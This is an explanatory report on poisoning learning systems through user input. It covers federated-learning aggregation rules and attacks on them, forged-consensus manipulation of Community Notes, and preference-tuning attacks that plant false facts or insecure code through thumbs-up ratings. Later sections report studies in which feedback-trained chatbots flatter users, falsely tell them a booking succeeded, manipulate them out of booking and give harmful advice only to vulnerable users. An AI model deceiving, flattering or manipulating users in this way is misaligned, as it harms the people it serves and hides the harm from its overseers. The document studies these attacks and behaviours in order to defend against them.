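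False alarms matter more when poison is rare. The word-frequency filter in the *Phantom Transfer* tests caught every answer containing the unusual trigger word, but it also flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset. If a company ran a filter with those error rates on a million conversations, 1,000 of them poisoned, it would remove all 1,000 along with about 36,000 clean ones. The judge flagged even more of the clean data, 7.8%, but without information about the attack it flagged at most 1.2% of the Phantom Transfer data.

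A false-positive rate of 3.6% would do little harm to most models if the filter removed data at random, but it could also mean that the filter removes everything from a group that makes up 3.6% of users. A filter that looks for unusual word frequencies tends to flag people who write in a dialect or discuss a specialised subject that is missing from the reference data. In the Phantom Transfer tests, the word filter responded to the formatting of code blocks, so on a general chatbot it might discard a lot of honest data from programmers.

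Removing these users' data can also make poisoning easier. Suppose a company has 40 honest examples and 10 poisoned ones on an unusual subject, so 20% of them are poisoned. If a filter discards half of the honest examples as abnormal but keeps all the poisoned ones, the poisoned share rises to a third.

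## Phones that train a shared model, and rules for combining their updates

In federated learning, the data stays on users' phones, so the company can't see or filter it. Google introduced the method in 2016 and has used it to train Gboard, its Android keyboard, to predict the next word.

In each round of training, a server sends the current model to a selection of phones that are plugged in and on Wi-Fi. Each phone trains its copy on what its owner has typed and sends back an update, which lists how much to change each of the model's weights. The server averages the updates, changes the model accordingly and starts another round. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a Japanese model whose training took 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each, over 38 days.

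An attacker can put false text on a phone and let it train as usual, which is data poisoning. Someone who controls the phone's software can also skip the training and send any update they like, which researchers call model poisoning. Model poisoning is more powerful because some harmful updates could not come from training on any text.

### Four alternatives to the average

Suppose five phones send the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 for one weight. The average is 10.8, more than ten times the average of the four honest phones. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that no rule based on a weighted sum of the updates can withstand even one malicious participant. They proposed a rule called Krum instead.

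| Rule | How the server combines the updates | Result here | Attackers it can withstand in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds them up and divides by their number | 10.8 | None |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight | 1.0 | Fewer than half |
| Trimmed mean | For each weight, drops the m highest and m lowest values and averages the rest | 1.03 | Up to m, which must be under half |
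| Norm clipping | Shrinks any update above a size limit, here 1.5, then takes the average | 1.1 | No set number |
| Krum | Picks the single update closest to its neighbours | 1.0 | Slightly fewer than half |

Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of phones and f is the number of attackers the server is meant to withstand. It selects the update with the lowest score. With one attacker among five phones, each value is compared with its two nearest neighbours, so 1.0 scores 0.01 and 50 scores about 4,800. The original version requires f to be below (n − 2)/2, or at most 48 attackers among 100 phones, according to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022). A variant called Multi-Krum selects several updates this way and averages them.

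These rules have weaker guarantees than the table might suggest. If the number of attackers stays below the limit, the median and the trimmed mean give a value within the range of the honest ones, but that range may be wide. With norm clipping, attackers who make up 1% of the phones can contribute at most 1% of the size limit to the average, in any direction they choose.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a limit on how far the update chosen by a slightly modified Krum can be from the average honest update. The squared distance is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the honest updates' own average squared distance from that average, where f of the n phones are attackers. For 100 phones, the multiplier is 6.75 with 10 attackers and 18 with 40. Krum therefore protects the model much better when honest phones send similar updates.

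### Attacks that stay within the normal range

The first successful attacks on these rules exploited the differences between honest phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes two. In one, by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), the attackers estimate the average and spread of the honest updates, then all send the same value, slightly to one side of the average.

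Suppose five honest phones send 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and two attackers both send 0.7. The attackers' values are less extreme than the honest 0.6.

| Rule | Result (the honest average is 1.0) |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.91 |
| Norm clipping at 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two at each end | 0.83 |
| Median | 0.8 |
| Krum | 0.7 |

All three rules that discard outliers do worse than the plain average. Krum picks the attackers' value because two identical updates are each other's nearest neighbours.

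A small shift matters most when the honest phones' updates only slightly favor one direction. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest phones send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is within the honest range, as guaranteed, but moves the model in the wrong direction.

The other attack, by Fang and colleagues (2020), adapts to the rule. The attacker works out which way the honest phones are moving the model, then looks for the largest push in the opposite direction that the rule will still accept.

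Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found a weakness in this attack. They tested it against a trimmed mean, on a model that reads handwritten digits. For about the first 1,000 rounds, only around 10% of the attackers' values changed direction from one round to the next, and the model made many errors. Later more than 40% did, so each round partly undid the last and the model recovered.

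Xie and colleagues' own attack randomly chooses whether to push each weight up or down, and keeps pushing it that way throughout training. The attackers don't need access to honest phones or knowledge of the server's rule. The researchers added 240 fake phones to 1,200 genuine ones and tested the attack on five datasets, against eight defences and the plain average. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the final model was at best slightly better than random guessing.

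Even in that attack, one person controlled all the fakes. In April 2026, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan showed in *XFED* that the attackers don't need to communicate with each other. Each infected phone calculates its own harmful update, in a direction fixed in advance, from its own data and the models the server has sent it. The attack got past eight defences in tests on six datasets.

### How many phones an attacker could control

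These attacks typically assume that the attacker controls about 20% of the phones. Mouri and colleagues point out that this means 200,000 devices in a system with a million users. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 20% would be about 200 million.

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, argued that an attacker could realistically control a far smaller share of phones. They put the limit at about 0.1% for someone who can only plant false data and 0.01% for someone who must break into the software. For Gboard, 0.01% would still be 100,000 phones. Buying them would cost $2.5 million at the paper's estimate of $25 per device, and the attacker would also need engineers to keep up with changes to the app.

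The researchers simulated federated learning with between 1,000 and 34,000 users. Even when the attacker controlled 1% of them, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and norm clipping kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point in most tests. Norm clipping needs far less computation than the other two and protected the models about as well. Limiting how much data each phone could contribute was also very effective against data poisoning.

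They concluded that even plain averaging was highly robust, which seems overstated. With 0.01% of phones hacked, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on one image dataset and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. For a dataset of handwritten characters, the paper gives the loss as ten points in one place and about two in another.

The average held up as well as it did partly because the server picked only 25 to 50 phones per round. If one phone in 10,000 is hacked, a round of 50 includes a hacked phone only 0.5% of the time. But a round of 6,500, the size Google used for Gboard, would include at least one about 48% of the time. Google therefore needs some limit on what one phone can do, and the differential privacy it uses to train Gboard provides one. This technique caps the size of each contribution, which is a form of norm clipping, and adds random noise so that nobody can tell what any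 one person typed.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also assumed that the company had already stopped Sybil attacks. Xie and colleagues instead assumed that an attacker could run fake phones in emulators on a laptop, as the researchers who attacked Waze did. Mouri and colleagues thought that device checks might expose such fakes, so they considered malware on real phones more realistic. The two sides disagree more about how many phones an attacker can get past the checks on participants than about the rules themselves.

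The 2021 tests covered only indiscriminate poisoning. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (March 2026), tested backdoors, a form of targeted poisoning that makes the model misbehave only on certain inputs. The study simulated 100 users with different kinds of data, computing power and connections. Between 1% and 10% of them were malicious. Each round, the server picked ten users at random and averaged their updates, with no defence.

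Several attacks that had looked almost unstoppable under ideal conditions became unreliable, and adding attackers didn't always help. On shopping records, one attack succeeded only at a setting that also ruined the model's general accuracy, which a company would notice. But several attacks still worked well on images and text. On another set of records, three attacks did poorly, while one called EdgeCase worked consistently. EdgeCase targets unusual inputs that few honest users have, so attackers make up a large share of the users with those inputs even when they are a tiny share of all users.

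Chen and colleagues also compared 14 federated learning platforms from companies and universities. Eleven listed no protection against poisoning, and the other three offered Krum or similar rules.

### Honest users who differ

Suppose 100 phones train a shared keyboard model, and ten of the owners use a dialect word that the others never type. For a weight that makes the word more likely, those ten phones send an update of 1 and the rest send 0. The average is 0.1, so the model slowly learns the word. The median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the ten highest and ten lowest values, so the model would never learn the word under either rule.

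Ten attackers trying to teach the keyboard a false word would send the same updates as the dialect speakers, so no rule that looks only at the updates can accept the dialect and reject the attack. Norm clipping lets both groups have a small influence, without having to tell them apart.

The loss can be large even when nobody is attacking. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on images divided unevenly among 1,000 honest users.

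| Rule | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|
| Average, trimmed mean or norm clipping | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum did so badly because it keeps only one phone's update in each round. A company that used it would give up nearly half of its model's accuracy to guard against an attack that might never happen.

### Updates the server cannot see

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need the individual updates, which can reveal what someone typed. Google's older system for Gboard therefore used secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, one phone adds a secret random number to its update and another subtracts the same number from its own. Each update is meaningless by itself, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds the updates together.

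With the five phones from the first example, the server would receive only the total, 54, which would show that something was wrong but not which phone was responsible. Phones can clip their own updates before sending them, but a hacked phone can skip that step. Companies often avoid the problem by not using secure aggregation, which only four of the nine industrial platforms in Chen and colleagues' comparison offered.

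In Google's new system, which Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, phones no longer train the model. They encrypt the training data and upload it to secure enclaves, sealed-off parts of a server whose contents even Google cannot read. An enclave can decrypt the data only if it runs a program that Google has already published, so outsiders can check what happens to the data. In a trial with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model trained this way did as well as the existing one on measures such as typing speed. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

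Google built the system for privacy and speed, but it should also make poisoning harder. A hacked phone can no longer send an arbitrary update, because the enclave calculates the update. The phone can still upload invented text, but Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoning the data is a much weaker threat than poisoning the updates. An enclave could also apply a median or a filter to individual contributions without revealing them to anyone. An attacker could look for gaps in most of the published program, although the system lets Google keep some of the processing of each user's data private.

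The new system also makes participation more equal. The old system was more likely to pick phones that were often available, which would have favoured an emulator left switched on all the time. During the Japanese training run, the old system used only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

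A median treats unusual contributions as suspect. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, instead looks for agreement between people who normally differ. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A large majority is not enough for X to show a note to everyone. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain the model behind this, which Meta also uses:

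predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average rating and i_u is how generously user u tends to rate. The last term represents shared viewpoint. Each user has a position f_u on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political leaning, and each note has a slant f_n on the same scale. If both have the same sign, the model predicts a higher rating. The note's helpfulness score, i_n, captures the support that the other terms don't explain.

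The system finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so the model attributes support to shared viewpoint where it can. X shows a note if its score is above 0.40 and its slant is between −0.5 and 0.5.

The table applies the formula to a simple case, with raters at −0.5 and 0.5 on the scale who are neither harsh nor generous, and μ at its usual value of 0.17.

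| Ratings | Helpfulness score | Slant | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people on each side, all "helpful" | 0.72 | 0 | Yes |
| 50 on one side "helpful", 50 on the other "not helpful" | 0.29 | 0.89 | No |
| 100 on one side, all "helpful" | 0.35 | 0.86 | No |
| The same 100, plus five fake users on the other side, all "helpful" | 0.53 | 0.48 | Yes |

In the third row, adding more people from the same side would not help. A crowd of like-minded fake accounts would achieve nothing, though it would win a simple majority vote or dominate Waze's speed formula. The last row shows a different weakness, because the five fakes are under 5% of all raters but the attacker's local share is 100% on their side, where agreement matters.

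### Forged agreement

In the attack that Selvam and colleagues studied, fake accounts first rate ordinary notes in ways that make the accounts appear to hold different views, then all endorse the target note. In a simulation based on X's public data, 100 fake accounts that each rated 100 notes ended up spread between −0.4 and 0.4 on the scale.

The team then counted how many recent notes an attacker could push above the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. Among notes that scored below the median, the share was 10.7% if fake accounts could fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and 7.0% within the range that the simulated accounts actually reached. Among all notes below the threshold, it was 27.2%, because many were already close. No note that raters had clearly judged unhelpful could be pushed above the threshold with so few ratings.

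The team estimated that promoting one note would cost $30.50. Ten accounts with verified phone numbers would cost $30 a month, and the time to cast ten votes would add 50 cents.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. The score is like the height, at the centre (0), of a straight line fitted to the ratings when they are plotted against the raters' positions. If everyone at −0.5 likes a note and one person at −1 dislikes it, the line slopes up towards the centre and the score rises.

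X already had some protection. It looked for accounts that kept rating the same notes and checked scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also required at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, which an attacker with accounts on both sides can easily supply. These checks work better against repeated attacks from the same accounts than against a single attack.

X has since added a defence that the team developed. It calculates the score a second time, using only ratings that X asked for, and blocks the note if the two results differ too much. Attackers lose the advantage of choosing what to rate, which fake Waze users also had when they voted to delete a crash report. If X asked a random 1% of users about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of roughly $3,000. Four of the paper's authors work on Community Notes, and the paper doesn't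 measure how well the defence has worked on the live system.

An attacker can also try to hide helpful notes. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. When about 20% of the raters marked down every helpful note with a particular slant, X's algorithm published none of those notes, while notes with the opposite slant were unaffected. In some simulations with polarised raters, 5% was nearly enough to hide all the targeted notes.

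The algorithm removes raters who disagree with its final decisions more than a third of the time. This worked while bad raters were rare. Once raters who marked down all helpful notes made up about 12% of the total, their ratings shifted the final decisions, so the filter no longer identified them as unreliable.

Suppressing a whole category of notes would still be a much bigger job than promoting a single note. The public data that Truong and colleagues used covered 1.15 million raters, and 5% of those is about 58,000. At Selvam and colleagues' price of $3 per account, that many accounts would cost over $170,000 a month.

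Requiring agreement can also block helpful notes when every rater is honest. In simulations of realistic conditions without bad raters, the algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of them. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) suggests giving more weight to raters who respond to a note's quality and not just its politics. On widely seen notes from before the 2024 US election, this version matched the standard model's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings. Simulated attacks also moved its scores much less. An attacker might still gain a high weight by rating honestly for a while, much as the fake accounts gained their positions on the political scale.

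### Medians of people's preferences

Researchers have begun applying robust aggregation to the human ratings used in preference tuning. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) represents each person's preferences as a list of numbers, takes the median of each number across people, and trains the model to suit those medians.

Suppose five people's preferences for formal answers are −2, −1, −0.5, 1 and 3, where a negative number means they prefer informal ones. The average is 0.1, so a system that averaged them would make the model slightly formal. If the fourth person claimed a preference of 5 instead of 1, the average would rise to 0.9. The median would still be −0.5, so the fourth person would gain nothing by exaggerating. The paper proves that honesty is each person's best strategy if people report these numbers directly.

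The proof covers people who misstate their preferences, but not one person who poses as several. Two fake users who both claimed a preference of 5 would raise the median to 1 and make the model formal. Chatbot users also don't report their preferences as numbers, so a company would have to estimate them from ratings. The estimate would be very rough for someone who has rated only a few answers.

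## Chatbots tuned on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

In March 2016 Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot that imitated the speech of young Americans, on Twitter. It took Tay down within 24 hours because the bot was posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust. Microsoft has not made enough public to show whether this was data poisoning, though people often cite it as a case. Tay's website carried the line "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, which suggests that Tay learned from users in some way. But The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that some of the tweets came from people asking Tay to repeat what they had written, which requires no learning. Tay composed others itself. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a "specific vulnerability"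 but did not explain it, as The Next Web (2016) noted. Tay may have updated its weights, stored users' phrases, or only copied the tone of the conversation it was in.

Researchers know much more about how ratings change a modern chatbot, because the training methods are public.

### How a thumbs-up changes a model

Preference tuning makes a language model more likely to give answers people rated well and less likely to give those they rated badly. A popular method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs pairs of answers to the same prompt and a record of which one someone preferred, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from such single ratings, which are more plentiful and cheaper to collect. It did as well as DPO or better on models with 1 to 30 billion weights.

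Training changes the model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For one rating, the KTO loss in its simplest form is

loss = 1 − σ( f × β × [ r − z ] ), where r = log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. The rating f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The fraction divides the answer's probability under the current model, π, by its probability under the version before the update, π_ref, so r is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term z measures how far the model overall has drifted from the old version, and β controls how soon the benefit of further change levels off.

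When an update begins, r and z are both 0, and the loss is 0.5 whatever the rating. Suppose β is 0.1, a common setting, and z stays at 0. Making an approved answer ten times more likely cuts the loss to 0.44, and making it a thousand times more likely cuts it to 0.33. Making a disapproved answer a thousand times less likely also cuts the loss to 0.33. Because z is subtracted, the model gains little from crude changes that affect all its answers, so it has to learn what made this particular answer good.

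The formula gives some protection against stray ratings. If someone approves an answer that the rest of the training is making much rarer, σ flattens out and that rating soon has almost no effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that when raters disagree about two answers to the same prompt, a KTO update favours the one that the majority prefers, while DPO can in the worst case favour the minority's choice. But like Waze's rule for fast and slow cars, this helps only where honest users outnumber the attacker, so it doesn't help on a prompt that only the attacker has rated.

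### An invented animal

Users can teach a chatbot something new by rating its answers, even though they can't write those answers themselves. Hilel and colleagues, from MIT and IBM, did this with a harmless made-up animal called the wag. Their attacker asks the model to choose at random between two sentences. One describes the wag as an animal from the African jungle, and the other gives an ordinary answer, such as that Wag is a dog-walking app. The attacker gives a thumbs-up if the model picks the animal sentence and a thumbs-down if it picks the other.

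The attack works best when the two answers are about equally likely, as a simplified calculation shows. If the model gives the planted answer with probability p, the attacker can approve it only that often. Each approval moves the model by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because an answer that is already almost certain can hardly become more likely. The average push is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds, 0.09 if p is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 if p is 1% or 99%. Disapproving of the ordinary answer adds the same amount again. If the attacker simply asked what a wag is, p would be close to zero, and the planted answer would almost never appear for the attacker to approve.

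The effect spreads to other conversations because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Raising the probability of the planted sentence after one prompt also raises it, usually by less, after similar prompts. In a second version of the attack, the researchers ended the attacker's prompt with the plain question "What is Wag?" so that the model would connect the planted answer with that question.

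They tested both versions on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights. The training set had 2,000 ratings, 200 from the attacker and 1,800 from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers that stood in for honest users. Training took less than an hour on one high-end chip. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions and counted how often it assigned a higher probability to the planted statement than to the ordinary one. For comparison, they tested an attacker who could write answers directly into the training data.

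| Attack | Planted statement preferred |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Random choice between two sentences | 51% |
| Random choice, with the question added | 65% |
| Direct access to the training data | 97% |

The paper also gives the starting figure as 0.05% in its passage on direct access, which would be one planted answer in 2,000 questions. This is probably 5% written as 0.05, with a percent sign added by mistake.

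The model's score on a short general-knowledge test fell from 63.2% to 62.9% with direct access, and stayed around 60% in the other experiments. A developer who checked only that score would have had no reason to suspect anything.

### False news among honest ratings

Zephyr had no prior knowledge of wags that could contradict the planted facts, so Hilel and colleagues also tried false news on subjects where it did have prior knowledge: a cancelled iPhone, a 9% fall in American share prices in one day, an emergency rise in interest rates and a jump in unemployment. They varied the number of poisoned ratings from 0 to 1,000 and the number of ordinary ones from 0 to 10,000, with 240 training runs for each combination.

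| Ordinary ratings | False headline preferred with no poison | With 1,000 poisoned ratings | Attacker's share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26.75% | 85% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% | 9% |

Using five times as many ordinary ratings reduced the effect of the attack from 58 percentage points to 41. That reduction is small given how far the attacker's share of all ratings fell.

This is at least partly because the ordinary ratings were about unrelated matters, so the attacker still supplied practically all the ratings on whether the Federal Reserve had called an emergency meeting. Honest ratings of answers about interest rates might have protected the model much better, but the team did not test that. Zephyr's makers had also already trained it on UltraFeedback, so it had little left to learn from the ordinary ratings. Fresh ratings from real users would probably have done more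 to counteract the poison.

In another experiment, the model was tuned on 5,000 ratings, 40% of which were poisoned. It then preferred code with a security flaw 53% of the time, up from at most 3% before the attack.

### Choosing a false answer and writing one

The multiple-choice scores greatly overstate how often users would have seen the planted claims. On a poster for a 2026 workshop, Hilel and colleagues compared these scores with the model's answers to open questions. The wag score was 65% on multiple choice but 11% on open questions, and in what appears to be the news test, the score dropped from 86.7% to 8%. A small shift in probability can change which of two sentences the model is more likely to produce, even if both remain very unlikely to appear in an ordinary answer. Still, if a chatbot gave false financial news in 8% of its answers to a common question, many people would read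 it. The insecure code turned up in both kinds of test.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar gap in an experiment with DPO. In a tenth of the training pairs, the preferred answer was hostile to AI although the user had not asked for an opinion. The models learned the preference, but it carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. This may be because DPO trains on the difference between two answers, and a model can widen that difference without making the preferred answer likely.

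Another weakness of the news test is that Zephyr preferred the false headline about a third of the time even without poison. Hilel and colleagues attribute this to using a fairly weak model that tends to make things up. The wag test may also have been too easy. The published settings list the same set of invented facts for training and testing, so some of the model's success could be repetition, although the paper also mentions a separate test set.

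The attack's effect on a commercial chatbot is uncertain. If a company trained on a million ratings, 10% of them would be 100,000, far more than one person could supply by hand. The company might also notice hundreds of requests to choose at random between two ready-made sentences, though an attacker could try to disguise them. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may already filter out such data, and they told the major providers about the attack. According to the poster, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the planted sentence in 43% of its replies to the attacker's prompt, so it does go along with the request. This doesn't show whether the ratings would reach a later version of the model.

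All the experiments in the original paper used KTO. In the abstract of the workshop version, Hilel and colleagues report that the effect persists with DPO, so the weakness is not limited to KTO. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies how to defend DPO against attackers who reverse the record of which answer people preferred. The wag attack might be difficult for such a defence to handle because the prompt asks for a random choice, so both sentences are proper replies and neither rating is obviously reversed.

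### How many examples an attacker needs

A large company is much safer than a small one if an attacker must supply a fixed share of the training data, but hardly safer if a fixed number of examples is enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied which of these applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text collected mostly from the web.

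Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, adding documents to the training text that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 100, the attack did not work. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as some of the others, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. The attack probably still worked because no clean document contains the trigger, so the models learn what follows it only from the attacker's documents, however much clean text there is.

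This result is about documents and does not directly apply to ratings. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model on written answers. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But in both cases the attacker writes the text that the model learns to imitate, which someone clicking a thumbs-up can't do. The team also did not check whether a behaviour planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns the model into an assistant, though in one test, more training on clean text gradually weakened the planted behaviour.

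For preference data, the evidence is mixed on whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. *PoisonBench* tested 22 models and found that attacks grew stronger as the poisoned share rose, and that larger models were not always more resistant. But in a dataset of fixed size, a larger share also means more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues note that earlier studies of poisoning after pretraining, including *PoisonBench*, did not vary the mix of clean and poisoned data to separate the two effects. Hilel and colleagues did so in their news test and found that both mattered. Their test went no higher than 10,000 ordinary ratings, which a popular chatbot could collect in minutes.

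An attacker with direct access to the data can succeed with a smaller share than the 10% used for the wag. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues needed to poison only 0.5% of the preference data.

Attackers who want to make a model worse at everything do need more poisoned data as the amount of clean data grows. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much less accurately a model predicts ordinary text after training on corrupted data. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. Unlike in a targeted attack, where only clean documents on the same subject reduce the effect, here every clean document does.

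An attacker can also target areas where honest data is scarce. Graf and colleagues point out that it may be easier to supply a large share of the web text in a language that has little of it. The same is probably true of ratings, since a chatbot with few users in a language will receive few ratings in that language.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

The best-documented case of ratings harming a commercial chatbot, the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, involved no attacker. Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery that could have confirmed their concern, and it followed the users' reaction instead.

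The reaction was weaker evidence than it seemed. If people rate flattery highly, training on their ratings produces a flattering model, which will then do well in any trial judged by ratings. Such a trial can show that the training worked as intended, but not that high ratings were the wrong goal.

The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so OpenAI did not single out the ratings as the cause. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, argued in a comment reproduced in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* that including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still described the ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It promised to test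 for flattery before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good.

Users of other chatbots also reward answers that may not be good for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Anthropic's Claude tended to give favourable ratings, at least in the short term, to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real exchange in which a user praised a model for an answer that broke its safety rules. A company that trained its model on all positive feedback would have included that praise.

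*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of 15 successive versions of a social chatbot, describes a more cautious approach. The developers used a model that predicted thumbs-up ratings only for ranking. They judged it unsuitable as a direct training target, partly because of flattery at the end of chats. For training, they relied on reward models, which use people's comparisons of answers to predict which one someone would prefer.

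Their twelfth version still went wrong. A reward model trained on users' conversations rated its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations inside the company, rated them higher only 43.7% of the time. The second model was closer to the truth, as one measure of engagement fell by 2.9% when the new version reached users, and the chatbot used far too many emojis. The developers now treat a large gap between the two reward models, or a score above 65%, as a warning that the chatbot has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. That comparison could catch a general slide into flattery, but it would probably miss a planted fact about wags, which would hardly affect the average.

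### Bad advice for 2% of users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how much honest but unwise ratings could change a model's behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the users' ratings with KTO, then repeated the process with the updated model.

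In simulated therapy sessions, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, rated the model well for supporting them and badly for warning them. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage them. In another test, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that they couldn't see. They rated the model badly if it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In political conversations, it came to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights, showed similar behaviour.

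Few real people would reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so a repeat of the therapy test had only 2% of users do so, while the other 98% rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from details about their lives and character. It gave harmful advice only to them, so an average over all users would have hidden the harm.

The 98% of users who weren't vulnerable couldn't outvote the 2% who were because, once the model could tell the two groups apart, only vulnerable users rated its conversations with vulnerable users. Three fake cars can similarly be the majority on a quiet road. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor triggered by a kind of person. They add that users could create one deliberately by rewarding behaviour that the model would then show only to people with a matching profile.

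The experiments used simulated users because repeatedly releasing such a model to the public would have been expensive and possibly unethical. These users were more consistent than real ones, who may reward bad advice one day and regret it the next. The experiments therefore show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does so in practice.

As one of two remedies, the team mixed examples from standard safety datasets into every round of training. This made little difference to the therapy sessions, even when these examples made up to 75% of the data.

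The other defence was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove any it judged harmful before training. The team tried giving this filter a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried training the chatbot to avoid the removed conversations instead of just discarding them. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was best in every setting, and combining them did not combine their benefits. In the therapy and political tests, the chatbot could still learn to behave badly from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking test, the filter ended the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This behaviour is harder to detect, because travellers would eventually discover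 a false confirmation but might never suspect that they had been manipulated into not booking.

Even without an attacker probing the filter, training pushed the model towards the edge of what the filter allowed, because conversations that barely passed still earned good ratings.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the damage, and they showed no difference when only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but left the therapy sessions about as harmful, so a developer could easily have concluded that the fix had worked. Language models detected the more blatant harm when given conversations like those used in training. But outside evaluators can't run this check without the company's help, because the company holds the conversations.

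## A coding assistant retrained every few hours

The flattering GPT-4o came as a single update, which OpenAI could identify and withdraw. Cursor's coding model, Composer, has learned from its users in much smaller steps. The fastest pace the company reports is one new checkpoint every five hours, which would add up to 144 in a month. A change in the model's behaviour could come from any one of them or build up over many.

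Cursor calls the method real-time RL. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The company first used it on Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025), Tab learned from whether people accepted or rejected its suggestions and handled over 400 million requests a day. Composer does longer jobs, such as editing files and running commands. Its users can keep an edit, undo it or complain about it in their next message.

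### What Cursor gained

Coding models are usually trained in simulated environments. In their March 2026 account, Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is fairly easy to simulate but the person directing the model is not, so they wanted data from real users. They also wanted it quickly, because this kind of training works best on data from the version of the model being trained. Older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

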